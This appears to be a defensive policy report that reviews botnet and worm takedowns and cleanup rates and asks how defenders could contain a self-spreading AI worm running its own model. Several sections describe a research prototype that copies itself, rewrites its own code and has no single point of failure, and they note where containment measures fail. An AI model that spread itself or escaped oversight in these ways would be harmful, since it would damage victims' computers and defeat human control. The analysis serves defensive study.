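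The police replaced the Emotet malware on servers they had gained access to with their own file, which infected computers were programmed to download as a routine update. The file cut each computer's connection to Emotet's operators but left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The servers also held the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected with Emotet at some point between April 2020 and mid-January 2021.

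Three months later, on 25 April, a routine distributed by Germany's federal police deleted Emotet from the computers that had received it. The police had waited to collect evidence and identify victims, who might have other malware to remove. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that they had redirected more than 50,000 systems by then. This is far below 1.6 million, probably because the larger figure built up over more than nine months, as owners cleaned some computers and others changed IP address. Jérôme Segura of Malwarebytes told Duo that the police would know how many computers had received the file but not how many had run it, since antivirus programs might have quarantined it first.

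Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). The antivirus company G DATA (2021) concluded that Emotet's old botnet had apparently been destroyed for good. The removal had therefore worked, but Emotet's operators built a new botnet with a partner's help.

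The new botnet was smaller for at least the first few months. By early March 2022 it had included about 130,000 computers in 179 countries, with little growth before mid-January, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022). Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point put Emotet's activity after its return at 50 percent or more of its level just before the takedown. But they do not explain how they measured activity, so the count of computers is the better guide to size. The operation stopped Emotet for about ten months and left it weaker for several more. That result depended on access to the servers, an update mechanism that accepted the police's file, and countries whose laws allowed the police to send it.

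### TrickBot: servers that came back

TrickBot could help Emotet because it had survived its own takedown. In September and October 2020, someone twice sent TrickBot's infected computers false settings that stopped them from finding their control servers. The Washington Post attributed a campaign against TrickBot to US Cyber Command. The operators began restoring the botnet within hours of the first attempt, though they probably lost several thousand computers, according to Intel 471's *Recent Trickbot disruption operation likely to have only short-term impact* (2020).

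On 12 October 2020 Microsoft announced that it had obtained a court order against TrickBot's servers. By 18 October it and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, or 94 percent, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020). The 128 included 59 replacements that the operators had tried to bring online after the takedown began. Microsoft returned to court for further orders, and in some cases it found and shut down new servers in less than three hours.

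Even so, Ladutska and colleagues counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the following 11 months, and in three of those months it was the most common malware they saw. The 94 percent was a share of the servers Microsoft knew about, and didn't measure how many infected computers had lost contact with their operators. TrickBot also had fallback routes, including a naming system with no central registry that a court could order to transfer a name. And the groups that distributed it could keep infecting new computers through spam.

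Microsoft aimed to keep TrickBot's operators busy until the US election on 3 November, not to destroy the botnet. It reported that they had turned from launching attacks to rebuilding. The disruption was useful, but it lasted only while Microsoft kept up the pressure. Intel 471 had predicted that lasting disruption would require removing the malware from infected computers as well as acting against the servers and the operators. It added that the operators could rebuild even after a mass removal, as Emotet's operators did a year later.

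### Home devices in 2025 and 2026

Recent operations have targeted botnets of television boxes, routers and cameras, whose owners rarely notice an infection. In March 2025 the security company HUMAN and its partners disrupted part of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet that HUMAN estimated at more than a million devices. Their measures included sinkholing some of the botnet's domains. When Google sued the botnet's unnamed operators that July, it put the number at more than 10 million. The companies may have counted differently, but their figures don't show that the first operation shrank the botnet much.

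On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. US investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while the Canadian and German authorities targeted the botnets' operators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice and Krebs on Security (2026). Together the four botnets had more than three million devices and had launched over 300,000 attacks that flooded websites and networks with traffic, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. Such device counts are uncertain. Akamai, a network company that took part, estimates that Aisuru and Kimwolf had between one and four million devices.

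In July 2026 the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a network that routed customers' traffic through other people's devices (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). The most recent large case is XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes that Google and its partners dismantled in early November. Google concluded that the boxes' Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware before selling them. It took legal action to shut down the domains and servers Videostrong used, and ended its dealings with the company. Experts involved in the operation expect that it will also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other infected devices (Krebs, 2026, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*).

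Each of these operations needed a company or a court with power over the domains and servers. There appears to be no public count of how many devices in the March or November cases stayed infected or have since joined another botnet. The announced totals therefore show how many devices the botnet operators may have lost control of, not how many were cleaned.

### What would an AI worm leave to seize?

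The effect of a seizure would depend on how much the worm relied on outside servers. Emotet stopped growing when its operators lost the servers they used to send the spam that brought in new victims. Conficker could spread without instructions. In May 2009, while the Working Group was blocking its domain names, it was still infecting about 50,000 computers a day by Symantec's estimate, though some of these were reinfections. An AI worm with its own model would also be able to spread without instructions.

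A criminal would probably still want a server to collect stolen files or rent out the infected computers. Seizing it would limit the harm to victims and might help investigators find the operator. They could also trace ransom payments and seize the proceeds, which Intel 471 suggested as a way to pressure criminals in countries that do not cooperate with Western police. These measures could make such worms less profitable and so less common, but they would do little to stop copies already spreading.

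Download sites would be a better target if the worm fetched its model from one. Blocking the downloads would keep the worm from gaining more computers to run the model on, though computers that already had it could go on using it. The site's records might also help defenders find victims, as a sinkhole does, although many downloads of a popular model would be legitimate.

Some infected computers might act as servers by running the model for weaker devices, but they would belong to victims. When Microsoft moved against TrickBot, it quickly disabled 62 of the first 69 servers it identified. The other seven were hijacked devices, mostly routers, and internet providers had to clean them without cutting off their owners' legitimate traffic. With an AI worm, every computer running the model could be a hijacked device that needs the same kind of cleanup.

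Without a domain name to take over, defenders would also lose the sinkhole's list of victims. They would have to find infected computers by their behaviour and could not easily tell whether the number was rising or falling. The police could not send out a removal file, as they did with Emotet, unless the worm had an update mechanism that would accept it. Conficker downloaded updates, but its author used encryption to keep anyone who registered one of its domain names from taking over the botnet.

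If there were servers to seize, defenders could probably act in time once they were organised. Microsoft's team shut down some of TrickBot's new servers within three hours, well under the 4.3-day limit for a worm that doubles every three days. But that team had studied TrickBot for years. Conficker's opponents met in Atlanta about two and a half months after the worm appeared. A worm that doubles every three days could have infected a million computers by then.

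## How were worms and botnets without a central server stopped?

Defenders have crippled several worms and botnets that had no central server, mostly by exploiting something specific to each one. WannaCry's code contained a check that worked as an off switch. The Mozi botnet collapsed when someone sent it an update signed with its creators' own key. Police from more than ten countries had to defeat Gameover ZeuS's peer-to-peer network and its backup system over the same weekend. An AI worm might have a similarly useful weakness, but defenders would have to find it while the worm was spreading.

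### Worms that needed no instructions

Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and WannaCry spread without instructions from anyone, so seizing an operator's server would not have stopped them. Patching gradually reduced infections, but it took months or years, and much of the early reduction had other causes.

Code Red stayed only in a computer's memory, so restarting the computer removed it, though the worm could come straight back if the owner had not installed the patch. On the 20th of each month it stopped spreading and began flooding the White House website's address with traffic, which the White House avoided by moving the site. The worm started spreading again on 1 August because some infected machines had the wrong date and had never stopped searching for computers to infect. Code Red II, a different worm that exploited the same flaw, was programmed to stop permanently in October 2001, but in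 2003 someone released a version with a far later end date.

Restarting a computer also removed Slammer, and Microsoft had published a patch six months before the outbreak. Internet providers could easily filter the worm because it sent all its packets to one port (a numbered entry point on a computer) that few people needed to reach from outside. The filters relieved the congestion, but unpatched machines kept sending Slammer's packets for years. The traffic fell abruptly in March 2011, and nobody seems to have established why. The security company Check Point saw another burst in late 2016.

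Blaster infected ordinary Windows computers in August 2003, less than a month after Microsoft published the patch. Infected machines were programmed to flood a web address that led to Microsoft's update service, but Microsoft avoided the attack by abandoning the address. Providers blocked the port that Blaster used, and Microsoft released a removal tool. An unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, which deleted Blaster and installed the patch but also clogged networks. Michael Bailey and colleagues reported in 2005 that Blaster was still active despite these measures.

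WannaCry first tried to contact a certain web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the unregistered domain in a sample on 12 May 2017, the day of the outbreak, and registered it. He wanted to track the infections and did not know that this would stop them. Registering the domain did not remove the malware or recover anyone's files, and it did not protect computers that could not reach the domain. In one week of December 2018, computers at about 630,000 internet addresses were still contacting it, according to Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the domain. If it had gone offline, the copies on those computers could have become active again.

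In each case the rapid growth ended within days, but the worm survived for years on machines that nobody patched or cleaned.

### Mapping and redirecting a peer-to-peer botnet

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected computer keeps a list of others, its peers, and regularly exchanges messages with them. An operator can give an instruction to a few machines and let it spread from there. But the machines have to accept messages from unknown computers, because no central authority confirms their identities. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, tested how far defenders could exploit this. They examined the 11 peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012, which belonged to four families: Zeus, Sality, ZeroAccess and Kelihos.

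Defenders begin by mapping the botnet. They can use a crawler, a program that asks one infected computer for its list of peers, then asks those peers for theirs, and so on. A crawler cannot contact computers behind home routers or firewalls, which made up 60 to 87 percent of the computers on the peer lists that crawlers collected. Defenders can also use a sensor, a computer of their own that joins the botnet and waits for infected machines to contact it. Routers let these connections through because they are outgoing. Over one day, a crawler found 22,351 internet addresses in the larger of the two Sality botnets, while a sensor found 912,090.

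The sensor's count was too high because some computers changed addresses, which also inflates a sinkhole's count. In the Zeus botnet, whose machines had identity numbers, the 193,000 addresses seen in one day belonged to only about 140,000 computers. The crawler's error was much larger, and it would matter for a worm on gaming computers. Most of these are behind home routers, so defenders who searched only from the outside would miss most of the infected machines.

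To redirect the infected computers, defenders first get the address of a sinkhole, a server they run, onto as many peer lists as possible. They then overwrite the other entries until the sinkhole is the only working peer on each list. They also have to keep the malware from switching to a backup route, which may mean answering its messages exactly as a real infected machine would. If all of this works, the sinkhole becomes the botnet's central server. Defenders could instead cut the links between infected machines, but Rossow and colleagues consider this a last resort because the defenders would lose their list of victims and could hardly try anything else afterwards.

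Some botnets withstood redirection much better than others. Researchers had already redirected two versions of Kelihos, in September 2011 and March 2012, and the third version had the same weakness. ZeroAccess was also vulnerable, because a prototype attack could overwrite an infected computer's whole list of peers. Sality was much harder to redirect because its machines favoured peers that had behaved reliably, which newcomers could not easily displace. Zeus blocked addresses that sent too many requests, and it had a backup system that would have undone a successful redirection within about a week.

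ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived of these botnets, even though it was fairly easy to disrupt. A botnet's survival is therefore poor evidence of a strong design, since it may only mean that nobody has seriously tried to stop it.

Defenders would ideally send the infected machines an order to remove the malware. This was possible with Storm, an early peer-to-peer botnet. In 2008 researchers showed that anyone could make Storm's machines run a program, because the botnet did not check where its commands came from. All the botnets active in 2012 checked commands for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Rossow and colleagues suggested that police might still be able to order a clean-up if they seized the equipment the operator used to create commands.

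### The operation against Gameover ZeuS

Gameover ZeuS was the peer-to-peer version of Zeus that had resisted redirection in those tests. It appeared in September 2011 and stole bank logins. The FBI estimated that victims lost more than $100 million. Researchers estimated that the botnet included between 500,000 and 1 million computers, a quarter of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014). It was not a worm, and most victims were infected through spam, which the operators usually sent through another botnet.

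Infected computers received instructions from one another and passed stolen data to the operators through chains of other infected computers. According to the Shadowserver Foundation (2014), a non-profit that helped run the sinkholes, a computer that lost touch with its peers would try a list of 1,000 domain names that changed every week. The names had six endings, including .com and Russia's .ru. Defenders had to take over the peer-to-peer network and block the domain names at the same time, because otherwise the operators could use one to repair the other. Several earlier attempts to redirect the botnet had failed.

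The preparations took most of May 2014. In *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*, a speech, Caldwell (2014), the head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that Ukrainian authorities seized and copied important command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk on 7 May. On 19 May prosecutors in Pittsburgh obtained sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian they accused of running the botnet. On 28 May they obtained civil court orders that let them redirect the infected computers to a substitute server. The FBI could record the computers' internet addresses and share them with organisations that would help the victims. The department said that nobody looked at the computers' contents.

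The takeover began early on Friday 30 May. Police seized servers in seven countries, but Caldwell said that seizures alone would not be enough, because criminals can quickly set up new servers elsewhere. Teams in the United States and The Hague therefore redirected the infected computers during the seizures, and worked around the clock through the weekend as the operators tried to regain control. Investigators also took over the backup domain names under five of the six endings, all except .ru, and pointed them at sinkholes. By Monday they had freed more than 300,000 computers from the operators' control.

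The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014) reported in July that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were in contact only with the substitute server. Clean-up was much slower, with the number of infected computers down 31 percent since the operation began about six weeks earlier. That is roughly 0.9 percent a day, whereas containing an AI worm that doubles every three days would require removing it from about 21 percent of infected computers a day.

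The operation succeeded despite the slow clean-up, because infected computers that could not reach the criminals were of little use to them and did not try to infect others. A computer infected with an AI worm, however, would keep attacking others. Caldwell expected the criminals to try again, and within two months a new version of Gameover ZeuS appeared, without a peer-to-peer network. Bogachev was in Russia and did not stand trial, although the United States offered a $3 million reward for information leading to his arrest.

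### ZeroAccess and Glupteba

Defenders attacked the ZeroAccess botnet twice in 2013. In July the security company Symantec used weaknesses in its peer-to-peer network to cut off about half a million of its roughly 1.9 million computers. The operators had already begun distributing a version without those weaknesses, so Symantec could not free the rest. In December Microsoft, working with the FBI and Europol, left the peer-to-peer network alone and targeted the operators' income. The operators made money by having the infected computers generate false clicks on advertisements. The computers received their instructions for this from servers at 18 internet addresses, and Microsoft got those addresses blocked.

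The operators sent out new instructions within a day, but soon afterwards they distributed an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG", which Microsoft took as a surrender. The security company SecureWorks nevertheless saw the false clicks resume in 2014 and again in January 2015. By then the botnet was a small fraction of its former size, and the operators did not seem to be adding computers to it. Attacking a botnet's income can evidently persuade criminals to stop investing in it. This works best when growth costs them money, as it did for ZeroAccess, whose operators paid others to install it. But an AI worm would continue to spread even if its creator lost interest.

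Glupteba shows how a botnet's operators can recover from a disruption if they have a backup route that nobody can seize. It had ordinary command servers, but if these went offline, the operators could publish the address of a new one on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that no company can edit. In December 2021 Google and its partners took down servers used by Glupteba, which Google estimated had infected about a million Windows computers. Google also closed accounts connected with the botnet and sued two Russian men. It later reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78 percent. But by June 2022 the operators had started a new campaign, according to the security company Nozomi Networks, which learned this partly by searching the blockchain for Glupteba's messages, which defenders can also read.

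### Hajime and Mozi

Hajime and Mozi are closer to an AI worm, because both spread by themselves from device to device and had no central server. Hajime appeared in 2016 and infected cameras, routers and similar devices, at first mainly by trying manufacturers' default passwords. Infected devices found one another through the public network that BitTorrent file-sharing programs use, so defenders could not have shut down that network without also affecting a great many ordinary users.

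Herwig and colleagues (2019) measured Hajime by repeatedly querying that network to see which devices were taking part. They found that devices joined and left frequently, and that the botnet could grow very quickly when its author added a new exploit. Restarting a device removes Hajime, so some of the devices that left had probably only restarted and could soon be reinfected.

There appears to be no public record of anyone taking Hajime down, and it is not known to have attacked anybody. Its author left a message claiming to protect the devices, and the malware closed some of the ports through which other malware could enter. Police had much less reason to pursue it than Gameover ZeuS, so its survival is weak evidence that a determined operation would have failed.

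The Mozi botnet infected more than 1.5 million devices after its discovery in 2019, according to The Record. It got in through weak passwords and known flaws, and used BitTorrent's public network. In July 2021 the Chinese research team 360 Netlab announced, in a message quoted by Security Affairs, that it had helped police arrest Mozi's author. The arrest did not stop the botnet, which kept infecting thousands of devices a day until August 2023, according to the news site OODA Loop.

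Mozi's activity then collapsed, first in India and a week later in China. ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) attributes this to an update that disabled the malware. Someone had sent the update instruction eight times, signed with the creators' private key. ESET therefore suspects either the creators or Chinese police who had the creators' willing or forced cooperation.

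The update stopped the original Mozi malware and replaced it, according to ESET's research site, WeLiveSecurity. It also turned off some remote-login services and blocked several ports. This probably mattered as much as stopping Mozi, because infected devices could otherwise have reinfected the cleaned ones. However, the update stayed installed on each device, as Mozi had, so whoever sent it may have kept some access to hundreds of thousands of other people's cameras and routers.

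### Which weaknesses might an AI worm have?

Apart from patches and filters, most of these successes depended on a design flaw, an arrest or the operators' own update mechanism. An AI worm would probably have design flaws too, because its programmers would make mistakes like any others. The Toronto prototype installed much the same software on every machine, so a mistake in such software could affect every copy. If the copies exchanged messages, defenders might be able to join the network, as they did with peer-to-peer botnets, and at least count the infected machines.

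Nobody can say in advance whether a flaw in the malware would let defenders do more than count infected computers. Rossow and colleagues raise the possibility of exploiting such flaws to remove malware remotely, but note that people considered this unethical at the time because a mistake could damage victims' computers.

Defenders would be lucky to find an off switch or an end date in a criminal's worm. Researchers can add such safeguards to their own worms, and Guan and colleagues used a cryptographic check to keep their prototype from accidentally running outside the test network. But they did not trust any safeguard inside the infected machines, because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. They enforced containment from the host computers, which the worm could not reach. Outside a laboratory, defenders would not have this outer layer, and an off switch they found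 in one copy might not work in another.

An update mechanism would be the most valuable thing for defenders to find. A criminal who wanted to keep control of the worm would have a reason to include one, but an AI system that had started copying itself might lack such a mechanism. If the mechanism checked signatures, defenders would also need the signing key, and they would probably have to catch the author or seize the author's equipment to get it. Mozi kept spreading for two years after its author was arrested, which suggests that an arrest would do little unless it yielded the key. Arrests are also slow, and Mozi's author was free for well over a year after the botnet appeared.

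Filters would be less effective than they were against Slammer if a worm broke into different computers in different ways, because providers could not stop it by blocking just one port.

### Did the Toronto worm really have no single point of failure?

Guan and colleagues write that disabling "any subset" of the infected machines would not neutralise their worm. They base this on two features of its design. Each copy can keep attacking without the copy that created it. A copy on a machine with no graphics card uses the model running on an infected machine that has one, and is designed to send its requests to another if that machine goes offline.

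Taken literally, the claim is too strong. The worm's design may have no single point of failure, but it depends on the minority of machines that can run its model. Only five of the 33 machines in the Toronto network counted as having a graphics card. If defenders had disconnected those five and any outside machines that supplied the model, the remaining copies would have had no model to plan attacks with. In an outbreak on home computers, thousands of machines in many countries could be running the model, and defenders would first have to find them.

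The main experiment did not test the redirection, because every request went through the first attacking machine. The separate trials with real graphics cards did not test what happens when several copies lose a card they all depend on. The copies also shared stolen passwords and divided up targets through common services, which might have been further weak points if they ran in only one place.

Nobody tried to stop the spread in any of these runs, and there appears to be no published test of any AI worm against an active takedown. Past peer-to-peer botnets give reason to wait for such a test before accepting the claim. Rossow and colleagues found that every botnet they studied was vulnerable to at least one kind of disruption, including those built to have no central weak point.

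Such a test is feasible because Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network and let vetted researchers apply for access to the worm. A defending team could then disconnect the machines with graphics cards partway through a run, patch some of the others, and check whether the surviving copies recover.

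## Who can clean infected home computers, and how fast?

Police, Microsoft and internet providers can all reach infected home computers, but only internet providers have come close to the speed needed against a worm that doubles every three days. When one provider cut infected customers off from most of the internet, 78 percent of them were clean within a week, or about 19 percent a day. Containing the worm would require cleaning about 21 percent of infected computers a day. But the provider could cut off only the customers it knew were infected, and few providers do this at all. Infections with the Conficker worm, which most owners had to deal with on their own, declined by about 0.13 percent a day.

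### Removal by court order

Police who send a command to someone's computer are changing that person's property, so they need legal authority. An American judge could once authorise searches only within a single district, with few exceptions, but a botnet's victims are usually spread across the country. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 2016, lets one judge issue a warrant for remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts. Investigators with a warrant still need a technical way into the computers, and they have usually used the one that the malware's operators built.

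In April 2011, US authorities used a civil court order to seize the domain names of Coreflood, a botnet that stole financial information. They pointed the domains to a sinkhole, which told the malware to stop running whenever an infected computer checked in. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) notes that Coreflood was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check that commands came from its operators.

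The government was at first wary of deleting anything, according to Krebs on Security, so the malware stayed on the computers and ran again after every reboot. The FBI later sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to some 24 victims, all of whom had agreed in writing (Krebs on Security, 2011).

Check-ins fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to under 100,000 on 22 April, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently*, or by at least 21 percent a day. Cleaning computers at that rate would be just enough to contain the AI worm. But the number of infected computers may not have fallen as fast as check-ins, because one computer checks in every time it restarts. The stop command probably also prevented repeated check-ins between restarts, which would have lowered the count without cleaning any computers.

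Many owners cleaned their computers. The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* reports that the Coreflood botnet shrank by nearly 90 percent in the United States. It attributes this to warnings that the FBI and internet providers gave victims, and to antivirus programs catching up once Coreflood could no longer update itself.

On 25 August 2023, the FBI began an operation against Qakbot, a botnet that criminals used to install ransomware. Investigators, who had gained access to the botnet's control panel, redirected its traffic through their own servers and instructed infected computers to download an uninstaller. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says that the FBI identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to have been infected. When the government announced the operation on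 29 August, Krebs on Security (2023) put the number cleaned at tens of thousands.

Removing PlugX, which hackers working for the Chinese government used for spying, took much longer. The French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled it in September 2023, and French police had taken over its infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the FBI tested and then used under nine warrants. The first warrant was from August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The operation cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks by the Justice Department's count, which is roughly 30 a day.

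The FBI has also repaired home routers. In early 2024 it used the Moobot malware to delete files that Russian military hackers had put on the routers, then blocked remote access to them, according to the Justice Department.

An FBI operation announced in April 2026 may be the closest precedent for cleaning up a worm that runs without outside commands. Russian military hackers had changed the settings of TP-Link routers in homes and offices. The FBI sent the routers commands that restored the settings and closed the hackers' way in. In its announcement, the Justice Department didn't mention a malware command channel or say how many routers were repaired in total. But these routers came from one manufacturer, and the FBI could test its commands on the affected models first. Gaming computers vary much more, and most are behind routers that block incoming connections.

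In two other recent cases, the authorities left internet providers and their partners to deal with the infected computers. The authorities and the security company CrowdStrike redirected the peer-to-peer botnet Sality at the end of August 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Rossow and colleagues had found Sality hard to redirect in tests more than a decade earlier. In November, investigators removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers. It had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). In both cases, the Shadowserver Foundation worked with providers to find and warn the victims.

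Most of these operations, like the one that removed Emotet, depended on malware that accepted commands. Even if an AI worm also accepted commands, one round of removal would not be enough. If police cleaned 90 percent of the infected computers in a day, a worm that doubles every three days would be back to its old size in ten days, unless someone had also fixed the weaknesses that let it in.

### Microsoft's removal tool

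Microsoft can reach far more home computers than the police can, because Windows normally downloads updates automatically. Since 2005 these updates have included the Malicious Software Removal Tool, which checks for common malware about once a month and deletes what it finds. Microsoft reported in 2006 that the tool had removed malware from 5.7 million computers in 15 months. In September 2007 the tool removed the Storm malware from more than 270,000 computers in about a week.

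A monthly tool is too slow for an AI worm that doubles every three days. The worm would grow about a thousandfold between editions, so each edition would have to clean 99.9 percent of infected computers just to keep the number from rising. A weekly edition would have to clean about 80 percent. Microsoft can issue extra editions, as it did in April 2011 to remove Coreflood, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*. Antivirus programs are better suited because they usually update at least daily. Either kind of program would need a reliable way to recognise the worm, and would have to leave alone the language models that people had installed on purpose.

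Automatic updates also miss some of the computers that most need them. Conficker turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and blocked access to security websites. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) write in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn updates off for fear that an update will disable their copy. Microsoft has said it sends security updates to those copies too. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that, at Conficker's peak, those with high rates of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as those with low rates. The comparison allows for differences in technological development but cannot prove that unlicensed software was the cause.

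### Cutting off infected customers

Besides warning customers whose computers are infected, an internet provider can restrict their connections. Some providers put these customers in a "walled garden", where they can reach only a few approved websites until they deal with the infection.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this method with a European provider that had several million customers. From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider put one group in a walled garden, where they could reach only 41 approved websites, including banks, webmail and sources of antivirus software. Customers who tried to visit any other site saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. The second group received the advice only by email, and the third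 heard nothing for 14 days. The researchers counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if they also saw no sign of Mirai in the next 21 days.

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean within 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted the connection and sent an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Sent an email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The walled garden accounts for only part of the 92 percent, since 74 percent of the customers who were not notified were also clean after two weeks. Restarting a device removes Mirai, so many owners probably got rid of it without knowing they had it. The walled garden still helped, although the groups were so small that the difference is only just statistically significant. The emails had no measurable effect. Only half of the 16 emailed customers the researchers interviewed remembered receiving one.

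Restarting a device does not fix the weak password or other flaw that let Mirai in. In the laboratory, Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Six caught Mirai again, after average times ranging from 2 to 47 minutes. Yet among 97 customers whom the provider had put in the walled garden before the trial, only five showed signs of Mirai again over five months. Some customers had disconnected the infected device, and some may have made it unreachable by resetting their router. But most customers who received no warning also stayed clean for at least three weeks, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain.

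Malware on a gaming computer might survive a restart, so an earlier study, mostly of PC malware, is a better guide. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,208 customers whose provider had put them in a walled garden. More than 40 percent had cleaned their machines within a day, 78 percent within a week and 93 percent within a month. Customers could release themselves the first two times by filling in a form, and 27 percent were still infected after their first stay.

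### Why Conficker lasted for years

Asghari and colleagues found a much slower decline when they analysed almost six years of records from Conficker's sinkholes. Nearly a million computers still had the worm in 2014, although its operators had abandoned it years earlier. After the peak, infections in the median country fell by 0.9 percent a week, or 37 percent a year. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims seem to have been slower than most people to replace or upgrade their computers.

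Several countries had set up national centres to pass information about infections to internet providers and help owners clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no clear sign that Conficker grew more slowly or disappeared faster in those countries. The German and Dutch centres said they had sent the Conficker data to providers, who may have ignored it because the worm no longer seemed dangerous.

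If so, they overlooked a useful warning, because a computer that still had Conficker was probably open to newer malware as well. About 15 percent of the addresses in the Gameover ZeuS sinkhole's records also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole's. Some of this overlap could come from different computers sharing an address, but a day-by-day comparison still found a 6 percent overlap.

These results are compatible with the walled garden's success. Çetin and colleagues measured what happened when a provider contacted particular customers and restricted their connections, while Asghari and colleagues counted infections across whole countries, where many owners may never have received a warning. Even the provider in the 2018 study restricted only 59 percent of the infected customers listed in one of its main data sources and 22 percent in the other. It did not restrict business or mobile customers,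 or anyone at weekends.

The difference is also partly due to when each study measured cleanup. Owners who act quickly soon drop out of the count, leaving those who are slow to act or never notice. In the 2018 study, more than 40 percent of customers were clean after one day, but from the end of the first week to the end of the month, the number still infected fell by only about 5 percent a day. The Conficker study followed such leftover infections for years. It also measured the net decline, so new infections offset some of the cleanups in its count.

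An AI worm that was still attacking other computers would give providers a stronger reason to act than Conficker did. But they would have to pay for the work and risk losing customers. Some customers in the Mirai study ran small businesses from home and complained that being put in a walled garden had cost them money. Çetin and colleagues concluded in 2019 that only a fraction of providers had walled gardens and that governments might have to make providers responsible for acting.

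### Releasing another worm

In 2003, the Welchia worm removed the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch without any action by owners or providers. It appeared a week after Blaster, got in through the same Windows flaw and restarted each computer after patching it. Its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004. But its aggressive search for new computers disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network.

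Releasing such a worm, even with good intentions, would be illegal in many countries, including the United States and Britain, because it changes people's computers without their permission. A warrant from an American court would not authorise changes to computers in other countries, where the worm would also spread.

There are also strong technical objections to releasing a counter-worm. The FBI tested its PlugX command before using it, and owners could undo the FBI's changes to their TP-Link routers with a reset. Nobody can test a worm on every computer it might enter, and a forced restart could interrupt a hospital system or a factory machine. A counter-worm that installed only one patch, as Welchia did, would leave many victims of an AI worm open to reinfection. It would also add to the suspicious traffic defenders have to sort through.

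### How the measured speeds compare

The table converts the results to average daily rates. For example, if 8 percent of customers are still infected after 14 days, the number infected has fallen by an average of about 17 percent a day.

| Cleanup | Measured result | Average fall per day |
|---|---|---|
| PC malware and Mirai, walled garden, first week | 78% clean in 7 days | 19% |
| Mirai, walled garden | 92% clean in 14 days | 17% |
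| Mirai, email only | 77% clean in 14 days | 10% |
| Mirai, no warning | 74% clean in 14 days | 9% |
| PC malware and Mirai, walled garden, first month | 93% clean in 30 days | 8% |
| Gameover ZeuS after the police operation | 31% fewer in about six weeks | 0.9% |
| Conficker, median country | 37% fewer in a year | 0.13% |
| **Needed for a 3-day doubling time** | | **21%** |

The walled garden's figures understate its value for containment. An infected computer stops attacking computers outside the home as soon as the provider restricts its connection, even if the owner takes another week to clean it. It could still attack other devices in the home, and could resume attacking computers elsewhere if the owner left the walled garden without removing the worm.

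Containment therefore depends mainly on how quickly providers could find infected computers. The table leaves out this delay because the walled-garden studies began counting when the provider learned of an infection. In the Mirai study, the provider's data source showed only about 10 percent of the infected devices that the researchers could see on a typical day. Even if the provider had immediately restricted a different 10 percent every day, it would have reached only about half the required rate. An AI worm could be harder to find than Mirai, which constantly searches the internet for new victims.

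With a million infected computers, providers worldwide would have to restrict more than 200,000 a day. Even if 1,000 providers shared the work equally, each would have to restrict over 200 a day, while the provider in the 2018 study averaged fewer than ten. About half of the customers restricted in the Mirai study contacted the help desk, so providers could expect roughly 100,000 requests for help a day.

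## Which controls on models, graphics cards and networks would still work?

Patching, dividing networks into sections and disconnecting infected computers would still work against an AI worm that runs its own model, because they don't depend on an AI company's servers or on the worm accepting commands. Controls on models and graphics cards would do much less, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and the chip rules now before the US Congress leave out home graphics cards. Detection software would help, but most of its alarms would be false while the worm was still rare.

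### Removing a model from hosting sites

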